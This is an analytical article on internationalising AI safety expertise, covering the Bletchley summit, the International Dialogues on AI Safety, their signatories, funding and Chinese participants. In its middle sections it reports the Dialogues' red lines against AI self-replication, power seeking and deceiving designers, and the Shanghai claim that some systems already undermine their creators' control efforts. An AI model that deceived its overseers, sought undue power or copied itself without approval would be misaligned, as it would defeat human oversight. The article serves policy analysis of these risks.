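# Efforts to internationalize AI safety expertise beyond Western networks

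## Why AI safety expertise was concentrated in the West, and what broader participation means

AI safety is research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. Some experts study how to make a model follow its developers' intentions, or look inside it to find out how it reaches an answer. Others test new models for dangerous abilities or help write the rules that companies and governments apply. For most of the field's history, these experts worked at a few universities, companies and charities in North America and Britain. Since 2023, three efforts have tried to bring in people from elsewhere. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are invitation-only meetings of Chinese, Western and other scientists. The International AI Safety Report has a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The Singapore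 Consensus is a list of research priorities from a government-hosted meeting.

Who counts as an AI safety expert depends on how the field is defined, and researchers disagree about that. Under the simplest definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?*, AI safety includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They argue that this definition fits badly with how people in the field talk, because they often use the term more narrowly. An engineer in Nairobi who checks a loan-scoring system for errors does AI safety work under the broad definition but probably not under a narrow one, so a count of experts based on the narrow one would probably leave her out.

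### How the field gathered in a few places

Much of the field developed outside university departments. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that formed from the early 2000s around linked ideas including effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions) and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Its early organizations included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions connected its members. The paper opens with an imagined recruit, an undergraduate at an American research university who joins a student group, reads the right books, takes a job building language models and follows the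 forums in the evening. Anyone with an internet connection could read those forums, but the student groups, employers and donors were much harder to reach from Lagos or Jakarta.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding some of academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. One strength they may have lost is a route into the field that scientists everywhere would recognize. Meanwhile, development of the technology moved into companies. Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips, yet the breakthrough that led to GPT came from OpenAI in 2018. As a few firms took over the leading models, first-hand knowledge of how those models fail also became concentrated in those firms.

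AI safety funding has also been concentrated in the West. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, describes a "one-donor field" until about 2023, when government money overtook philanthropy. It calls the result international, although the funders it lists are all Western: two British bodies, the US National Science Foundation, Canada, Australia and the European Union.

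Effective altruism can't be the whole explanation, because research on bias in AI has different intellectual roots and shows the same pattern. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted papers from 52 countries and found that the United States accounted for 48.7% of those it classed by first author. The United States does not dominate AI research as a whole, either. *The state of global AI research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that the five largest producers of AI articles between 2017 and 2022 were all Chinese institutions, while the United States led in safety research. Neither effective altruism nor the general distribution of AI research seems to fully explain why research on what might go wrong with AI has leaned American.

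### What publication counts capture

The most recent count of AI safety articles by country comes from ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
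| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |

The United States leads on these measures, by a wide margin among the most-cited work, but it is far from having a monopoly. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third among organisations, behind Carnegie Mellon. India's output is growing from a very low base, and its articles have received few citations so far.

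The lower American total in the table almost certainly reflects a change in how articles were counted rather than a sudden American decline. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, to the United States. The later window replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the American total because output was growing.

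CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* (2026), a newsletter's digest of Stanford University's AI Index, shows a larger shift in accepted papers on "responsible AI" at selected conferences. Between 2024 and 2025, China's count rose from 322 to 812, while the United States' fell from 788 to 394. China's general growth in AI publishing might explain its rise, but not why the American number halved in a year. The United States still leads over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. If the 2025 figures hold up, Western dominance of published work is already fading, though one year is thin evidence.

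All such counts are incomplete. ETO says its data omit articles published only in Chinese and all non-public research, which would include much of the work done by companies and government testers. A machine-learning model classifies articles as safety research under a deliberately broad definition, and it makes mistakes. Work under another name, such as reliability engineering or content regulation, is counted only if the model classifies it as safety research. The omissions probably make China's contribution look smaller than it is, though by how much is unclear. Article counts also don't measure standing, such as whom governments consult and who drafts the documents.

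### Bletchley

Governments took up the question of who has a say in AI safety in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which promised support for an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government claimed that the signatories represented most of the world's population and economy. Its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded a concern that developing countries may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects. It also announced that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair a report on the science, with advice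 from a panel of "representatives from participating countries". In February 2024, Bengio went further in the UK government press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, promising that the signatories would "all have a hand in its writing". But the same press release gave the panel the job of advising, which is a different power from writing, and social scientists had studied that difference for decades.

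### Pitkin, Arnstein and Haas

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists four. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives obtained their position and whether anyone can hold them to account. Symbolic representation depends on whether the group accepts the representative as standing for it. Descriptive representation means the representative shares the group's features, interests or experiences. Substantive representation means acting on the group's behalf.

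A country can have descriptive representation without substantive representation, or the reverse. A Nigerian computer scientist who joins an international panel immediately gives Nigeria descriptive representation. But Nigeria gains little substantive representation if she never raises issues that affect the country, or if nobody listens when she does. A Swiss colleague might in principle press the same concerns more effectively.

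It is harder to say what acting for a country would require of a scientist. Pitkin imagines attending a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with figures. She would serve him badly if she did what he would have done. An expert nominated by a government is in a similar position, but must also follow the evidence when it embarrasses that government. So a more sensible reading of substantive representation on a scientific panel is that the expert makes sure the panel properly considers evidence and harms from her part of the world. It can't mean obeying the government. Accountability has to be looser too, since no public can vote a panel member out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second kind of accountability, from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, in which representatives explain what they did and why, as an expert panel can do.

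*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power participants hold. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme for poor urban districts, and she sorted what she had seen there and in similar programmes into eight rungs. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and she calls them tokenism. Under placation, people may advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give participants a real share in decisions.

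Two of Arnstein's cases carry over well to expert panels. In New Haven, officials presented a plan that residents had not helped to draw up and asked for a show of hands on each part, such as a health clinic. One observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein classes both cases as consultation, a low rung on her ladder of participation, but the Denver residents still changed the plan. Participants' formal power and their actual effect therefore need to be assessed separately.

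Arnstein admits that neither side is a single bloc and that a real-world ladder might have 150 rungs. Her ladder also fits science imperfectly, because scientists have no claim to power over a finding comparable to residents' claim to power over their own neighbourhood. A well-supported result should stay in a panel's report even if nine out of ten members dislike it. But evidence doesn't settle which risks to study first, how much space each deserves or which gaps in knowledge matter most, so the ladder applies fully to those choices.

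The third theory explains why governments listen to experts. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on international policy coordination, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy project. Officials who face a technical problem they don't understand, such as damage to the ozone layer, turn to specialists to interpret it. As specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence grows and their view of the problem becomes established there. Haas notes that the distribution of power among states limits how far governments follow expert advice.

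*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* applies this concept to the field, which suggests two ways of widening it. Organisers can recruit people from new countries who already share the community's beliefs, or they can admit people who may alter those beliefs. The second approach would change the field more, but it is riskier because experts' authority with governments depends partly on shared tests of validity. Agreement among newcomers proves little either way, since the evidence may have persuaded them. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argues that later research focused too narrowly on scientists. This criticism is relevant to AI because the officials who commission a report and the companies that own the models may shape it as much as any professor.

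### Five questions and an invented panel

Together the three theories yield five questions to put to any international expert body.

1. Who chose the participants? This is Pitkin's formalistic side: a person whom organisers pick answers to different people from one whom a government or a scientific academy nominates.
2. Who set the scope? Haas expects those who frame a problem first to shape the later bargaining, and the New Haven residents could vote only on items that others had picked.
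3. Who drafted? In Haas's account expert advice is interpretation, and whoever writes the text does most of the interpreting.
4. Who settled disputes? Arnstein's line between placation and partnership runs through the right to decide.
5. What changed because they took part? This is the test of substantive representation, and Denver passes it.

Suppose a ministry plans a report on AI and asks ten governments, including its own, to name one scientist each to a panel. The ministry chooses the subject, and two researchers at a university in its capital write the text. The researchers show the panel two drafts, receive 200 comments and decide which to accept.

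The ministry set the panel's scope and chose the ten governments that each appointed one member. Two people from one country do all the drafting and have the final say on disputes. This is placation on Arnstein's ladder of participation, where participants can advise but those in power keep the right to decide. Inviting ten more countries would not change this. The current ten members would have more power if the ministry required the drafters to answer every comment publicly or let members publish a dissent.

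The fifth answer is still open. Suppose the writers accept 150 comments, or 75% of those submitted. Of these, 149 correct wording and references, and one, from the Kenyan member, leads to a new chapter on fraud in mobile payments. That comment matters more for judging participation than the other 149, but the acceptance rate would not show this. In real cases the evidence is usually poorer. Drafts and comments may stay private, a member may persuade a writer by telephone without leaving a record, and a member who likes the draft has no reason to change it. A lack of visible change is therefore only weak evidence that nobody listened.

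### Counting by institution and role

Counting members is still useful if the rule is clear. The most workable rule is to count them by institution and role, not nationality. A Western institution is one in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Norway, Switzerland, Australia or New Zealand. Chairs, writers, advisers and reviewers need to be counted separately, because a single total would make the invented report look like the work of ten countries.

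The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit were far more geographically varied than the experts. By this rule, 17 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are outside the West. The list of attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes 46 academic and civil society bodies, only six of them from outside the West: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI in Beijing, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, the National University of Singapore and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the 40 industry bodies, 20 had American headquarters, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

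The rule has obvious faults. It counts a Kenyan at Oxford as Western but not a Briton at the National University of Singapore. It also places Japan and South Korea outside the West, so a body could look broad with no member from the Global South (Africa, Latin America and developing Asia, with China counted separately). Only two of the six bodies above, the African Commission and Córdoba, are in the Global South. People's views also can't be inferred from where their institution is. A researcher at Tsinghua may share all four of Haas's bonds with a colleague in Berkeley, while two close colleagues at Oxford may disagree about whether loss of control is a serious risk.

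## International Dialogues on AI Safety: how private meetings produce joint statements

In October 2023, while Britain was preparing for the Bletchley summit, four computer scientists began a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western experts: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu, a Chinese internet company. The series, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has had five meetings, first near Oxford and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants come by invitation, talk for two or three days and sign a joint statement. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, they also presented the statement to current or former officials.

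### Track two dialogue

Diplomats call official talks between governments "track one". Track two dialogue covers the same matters, but the participants don't formally speak for their governments. A professor can suggest that two rival countries inspect each other's data centres, and no minister has to disown the idea if it is poorly received. Participants take the ideas that are well received home to officials they know. The method needs people whom ministers listen to but who aren't ministers themselves, which is one reason such meetings tend to be small and senior.

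Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the Dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. This flattering comparison comes from the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. The Dialogues always publish a statement with names attached, so participants give up some deniability in return for publicity.

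The Dialogues are also not strictly track two, because some signatories come from government or intergovernmental bodies. Karine Perset, who ran the AI division of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, signed the Oxford statement. Ong Chen Hui, a senior executive at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed the Venice statement. Some of the Chinese signatories also work for state bodies.

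### From invitation to signature

The first meeting almost certainly took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, because the Ditchley Foundation was one of the organisers. The series' own site, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, gives this location, though Noema gives Bletchley Park. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an announcement from the American research group FAR.AI, FAR.AI ran the event with the foundation and with Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

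The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a US non-profit, now organises the dialogues. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced its independence in May 2025. The two organisations remain linked through Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity. Heide was already a China specialist when he co-founded SAIF. His FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*, lists research on Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute, and earlier work on Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies and two consultancies.

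SAIF usually hosts the dialogues with a partner. In Shanghai it had two, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao. In London the partner was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director, Robert Trager, had signed the three previous statements.

The Beijing meeting, held over two days in March 2024 at a hotel beside the Summer Palace, shows how the process works. On the first day the scientists presented their research, discussed possible regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this did not commit them to anything.

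The Venice meeting that September was similar but longer. The first day's sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test AI systems), verification and international governance. Policymakers, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, arrived on the second day. FAR.AI's account of the meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), confirms that the scientists developed the statement before presenting it to the policy experts. Robinson is still listed as a signatory, so a signature shows that someone endorsed the text, but not necessarily that they helped write it.

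Participants did not necessarily sign the statement. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent participant in the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but his name is missing from the signatories. He may have objected to the text, his position may have made signing awkward, or he may have left early.

Most of the drafting happens in private. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that scientists and governance experts drafted and signed the London statement over three days. The statement contains well over a thousand words of detailed policy on cybersecurity and biology, so someone probably arrived with a draft. A Chinese-language page, Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), prints the English version as the original and the Chinese as an official translation,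 but the two differ on what is at stake. The English version gives "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese version gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

The numbers look like a mistake, but a second mismatch, over the definition of "non-state actor", might matter more. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote covers actors without government authorisation. A criminal group that hacks with a government's approval could therefore fall under the English definition but probably not the Chinese one. Somebody may have negotiated that wording, or a translator may have tidied it up.

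The public can find out who convened and hosted the meetings, who signed, what they signed and roughly how the days ran. The series' site has no explanation of how the organisers choose whom to invite, no list of people who declined, no drafts and no record of disagreements. For the five questions, this means the convenors choose the participants and presumably set the scope, but it is not known who drafts the statements. Nobody has to sign, so in a dispute over wording, a participant whose name the organisers badly want has real bargaining power. That would put a senior Chinese or American scientist well above placation, the rung of Arnstein's ladder where people only advise. A doctoral student, such as the one who attended in Oxford, presumably has much less bargaining power.

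### What the five statements ask for

The Oxford statement warned that only coordinated global action could prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from posing unacceptable risks. It called on governments to register powerful models and on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It also proposed red lines, with immediate shutdown for any system that crossed them. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Bengio argued that developers should demonstrate safety before they train or deploy a system. Russell added that if they can't, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

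Beijing supplied the red lines. There are five:

- Replication and improvement. No system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", in the wording that Silicon UK reported. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- Power seeking. No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
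- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- Deception. No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The other lines depend on the one against deception, because a test is unreliable if the system can fool the tester. Some lines are also easier to enforce than others. A laboratory can roughly check whether a model crosses the weapons line by comparing what people achieve with and without its help. The line on power seeking is harder to check because it depends on the meaning of "unduly". If a company lets an AI system handle its purchasing and the system gradually gains influence over hundreds of suppliers, someone has to judge whether it has crossed the line, and the statement does not specify who.

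The Venice statement dealt with part of that problem. The signatories called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it and none can secure it alone. They first proposed emergency preparedness agreements and institutions, including an international body to bring national safety authorities together. Experts and authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans, and states could enforce the resulting standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance. The second proposal was a safety assurance framework, under which developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system won't cross red lines such as those in the Beijing statement. Regulators usually have to show that a product is dangerous, so this would reverse the burden of proof. Finally, the signatories wanted funding for independent research on safety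 and verification, so that outsiders could check what developers or states claim. Without such checks, rivals are unlikely to keep an agreement for long.

Futurism, a technology news site, criticised the Venice statement for being vague about the risks. That is fair, though the earlier Beijing statement had described several of them. *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, wrongly labels the Venice statement as "enacted" by a multinational organisation. The statement is non-binding and was signed by about thirty private individuals.

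Deception was the last of five red lines set in Beijing, but by the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai it had become the main subject. The Beijing statement had sought to prohibit deception in advance, whereas the Shanghai signatories cited examples of it and wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for mandatory safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after release, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also wanted global, verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers don't have to add safeguards afterwards.

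At the London meeting in April 2026, the focus shifted from AI systems acting on their own to people misusing them. The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities by April 2027. They wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and they thought some damage was already likely.

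Their remedies for cyberattacks are much more specific than anything in the earlier statements. They want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, delay. They also want a legal compact to back this up, because voluntary commitments aren't enough. Developers should vet defenders and give them early access to new models so that they can repair flaws first. Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't recall.

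The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, and proposed tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

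The statement assigns responsibility for coordination to "leading AI jurisdictions", naming "the US and China in particular". That makes sense if the aim is to restrain the countries that build the most capable systems, but it gives countries that build none very little to do. The shift to non-state actors may also have a political explanation. The US and China can both fear terrorists and criminals without accusing each other, so both probably find a warning about non-state actors easier to accept than a limit on their own laboratories.

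### Who signed

The table applies the counting rule from the previous section to the lists IDAIS publishes for the first four meetings. For the few people listed without an institution, the count uses their known employer or base.

| Meeting | Signatories | Chinese institutions | Western institutions | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
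| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 18 | 2 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| London, April 2026 | no total given | – | – | – |

For London, Tsinghua University names the four founders and mentions "numerous other" researchers but gives no number. The earlier figures could be off by one or two, because FAR.AI's copy of the site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists one more name each for Oxford and Beijing and two more for Venice, including Ya-Qin Zhang.

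The share of signatories from Chinese institutions grew from about a fifth in Oxford to almost half in Shanghai. The Western totals include staff from organisers SAIF and FAR.AI, who account for five signatures in Venice and four in Shanghai. Without those four, Chinese signatories in Shanghai outnumber Western ones by 15 to 13.

Only three of the 106 signatures on the four lists belong to people at institutions outside China and the West. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed twice, and Ong signed once. Nobody signed from Africa, Latin America, India, Japan or South Korea. By Pitkin's descriptive measure, the Dialogues represent China, the West and Singapore.

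The statements also share many signatories. The 106 signatures come from 58 people, six of whom signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Gleave, Heide and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield. The share of repeat signatories rose from 11 of 24 in Beijing to 21 of 32 in Shanghai. Some increase was inevitable, because the pool of past signatories grows with each meeting. Still, 11 people signed for the first time in Shanghai, eight of them from Chinese institutions.

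Few signatories work for the companies whose behaviour the statements are meant to change. Senior people from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed in Beijing and Venice. ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of StepFun, another Chinese developer, signed in Shanghai. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. The first four lists of signatories include nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

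### Who pays

The grants on public record come from three sources. Open Philanthropy, an American funder with close ties to effective altruism, recommended two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513 "to support its work on AI policy". The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the Dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, lists two made in 2024 by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype: $580,000 for SAIF and $500,000 for the Dialogues. The grants total about $2.7 million, 83% of it from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. This excludes anything the co-hosts in Venice, Shanghai and London paid.

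Tallinn has also funded many of the participants' organisations. He gave $4 million in 2024 alone to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. He has also funded FAR.AI, Trager's initiative at Oxford, a Cambridge programme run by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs. If Heide is included, at least six of the 17 Western signatories in Shanghai lead or founded an organisation that Tallinn has funded.

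This doesn't show that donors bought the conclusions. Bengio and Russell would be eminent without any grant, and an American foundation has no obvious hold over the Tsinghua dean who signed the same text. The grant descriptions set no conditions on what the scientists should conclude or whom SAIF should invite. The money probably has more effect on which meetings take place, and therefore on their subjects, than on what the scientists conclude. Open Philanthropy files its SAIF grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and a donor with that focus has little reason to pay for an international dialogue on a subject such as AI and unemployment. Support from Packard, a general-purpose foundation, suggests that funding may be spreading beyond the field's usual donors, though its contribution is so far the smallest of the three.

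SAIF takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This is a meaningful safeguard for a body that wants to regulate them, but a limited one, because Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

### Did governments or companies act on the statements?

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang described the dialogues' joint statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for many governments' policies, including China's. He is well placed to know about China, but he is also a founder of the series, and he did not name any specific policy.

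Several of the demands later appeared in official or company documents, but most of them had also appeared before the joint statements, so it is hard to tell whether the statements had any influence.

The most suggestive link between the Dialogues and a company's promise concerns the red lines. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier. The Dialogues may have helped to persuade Zhipu, but they can't have given the industry the idea, because Anthropic had published a policy built on such thresholds in September 2023, before the Dialogues existed. OpenAI followed that December.

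In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed an open letter at the UN General Assembly that asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", as reported in Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The letter appears to have borrowed the phrase directly from the Shanghai signatories, who had asked for verifiable red lines two months earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, signed both. The open letter is also a demand and does not bind any government.

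In November 2024, weeks after the Venice statement called for cooperation between safety institutes, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its mission statement builds on an agreement from the Seoul summit in May, four months before the Venice meeting, so the launch doesn't by itself show that the Venice call worked. Eleven of the Venice signatories came from China, which wasn't a founding member of the network.

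Chinese officials had also spoken about human control of AI before scientists at the Dialogues asked them to. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, telling the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The Chinese government was therefore already somewhat receptive to the idea when the scientists met in Beijing in March 2024.

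The best evidence of influence comes from China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the association's creation a victory for a group of Chinese policy thinkers who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and an example of how ideas about AI safety spread across political systems. This is close to Haas's prediction that experts will carry a shared view of a problem into their own governments. Carnegie is more cautious about how much influence the association will have within China. Carnegie also has a stake in this account because its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement. The ideas could also have reached China by many other routes, such as published papers or the Bletchley summit.

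After London, events moved in the direction the signatories wanted. In June 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States and its four closest intelligence partners warned that frontier AI would transform hacking within months, according to The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the United States and China began a government dialogue on AI that September, around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. Hendrycks signed the Shanghai statement, but the timing of these events doesn't point to the Dialogues in particular as a cause. Intelligence agencies have their own evidence about hacking, and other unofficial channels were also active. In November 2025, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had held a track two meeting with Chinese experts in Beijing,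 which produced a statement asking for cooperation against the misuse of biology by non-state actors. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in another track two dialogue, on AI and national security, discussed the prospects for renewed official talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

It is plausible that the Dialogues have influenced policy, especially in China, but nobody has demonstrated it. Proof would require something like an official's memo that cites a statement, or a policy that copies a feature found only in one. Track two diplomacy makes such evidence scarce by design, because officials can use an idea without admitting where they heard it. The lack of proof therefore counts only weakly against the Dialogues. It also lets supporters claim almost any later agreement as a success, so such claims deserve less weight.

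### A small forum of people who agree

There is a good case for keeping the meetings small. Chinese and American scientists take some risk when they discuss the weaknesses of their countries' AI systems with each other, and they are more likely to do so with people they have met before. Inviting the same people back can make the group look closed from outside, but it builds trust. The participants' seniority also helps. Senior Chinese officials would have been unlikely to attend the second day of the Beijing meeting if the researchers had been unknown. A group of 24 people can also agree on five red lines in a weekend, which might take a body with a delegate from every country much longer.

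The objection is that the organisers mostly invite people who already agree, then present their agreement as a discovery. There is some evidence for this. Bengio, Russell and Zhang all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction five months before the first meeting. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but thinks such fears are badly overblown, is on none of the first four lists. It isn't public whether anyone invited him. The Dialogues seem to have widened the field mainly by recruiting people who share its beliefs.

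The Dialogues are best at getting scientists from rival powers to agree on questions such as verification. Someone sceptical of AI risk would add little to that work, so the objection is weaker than it looks. People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about who should inspect whom, and those from rival powers often do. It is therefore an achievement when an American and a Chinese scientist who both fear loss of control endorse the same text on verification.

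The founders' choice of participants is a much bigger problem when the statements are presented as the view of science or of the world. A government can't infer from a consensus among people the founders picked how common their views are among AI researchers, in China or anywhere else. The headline on the Venice statement referred to "Western and Chinese scientists", which was accurate apart from the two Singaporean signatories. The series' site describes the dialogues as a gathering of senior scientists "from around the world", which is inaccurate. In London the signatories asked governments to pay particular attention to regions where weak biosecurity "create[s] shared vulnerabilities", but the first four meetings had no signatory from Africa, Latin America or South Asia who could have said what those regions needed.

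## Chinese participants: their independence, their influence and China's own networks

Chinese scientists are by far the largest non-Western group in the Dialogues, but it is hard to tell how much they broaden the field. Most of them work for public institutions in a country where openly criticizing government policy is risky, so outsiders can't easily know whether a Chinese scientist who signs a statement is expressing their own judgement or the government's preference. It also matters whether anyone in the Chinese government listens to them.

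### Six recurring names

The same people appear at meeting after meeting. Most of the posts below come from Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, and AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), the founding statement of a research network.

| Name | Main posts | Ties to the Chinese state |
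|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University; dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Joined a meeting with Shanghai's party secretary in July 2025 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University; former president of Baidu | Works at a state university |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University; dean of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and of Schwarzman College | Chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance from 2019 |
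| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Sat on the same committee; his institute contributes to "national strategies" |
| Zhou Bowen | Director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Runs a state-backed laboratory |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive of Concordia AI | No known official post |

Xue probably has the closest ties to government of the six, and he also works easily with international organisations. At the 2026 World AI Conference, he chaired a discussion at a forum that three UN agencies supported (Tsinghua University I-AIIG, *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action*, 2026). There he presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries. That October, he wrote in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (Xue, 2026) that global AI governance had moved from forming a consensus to building institutions.

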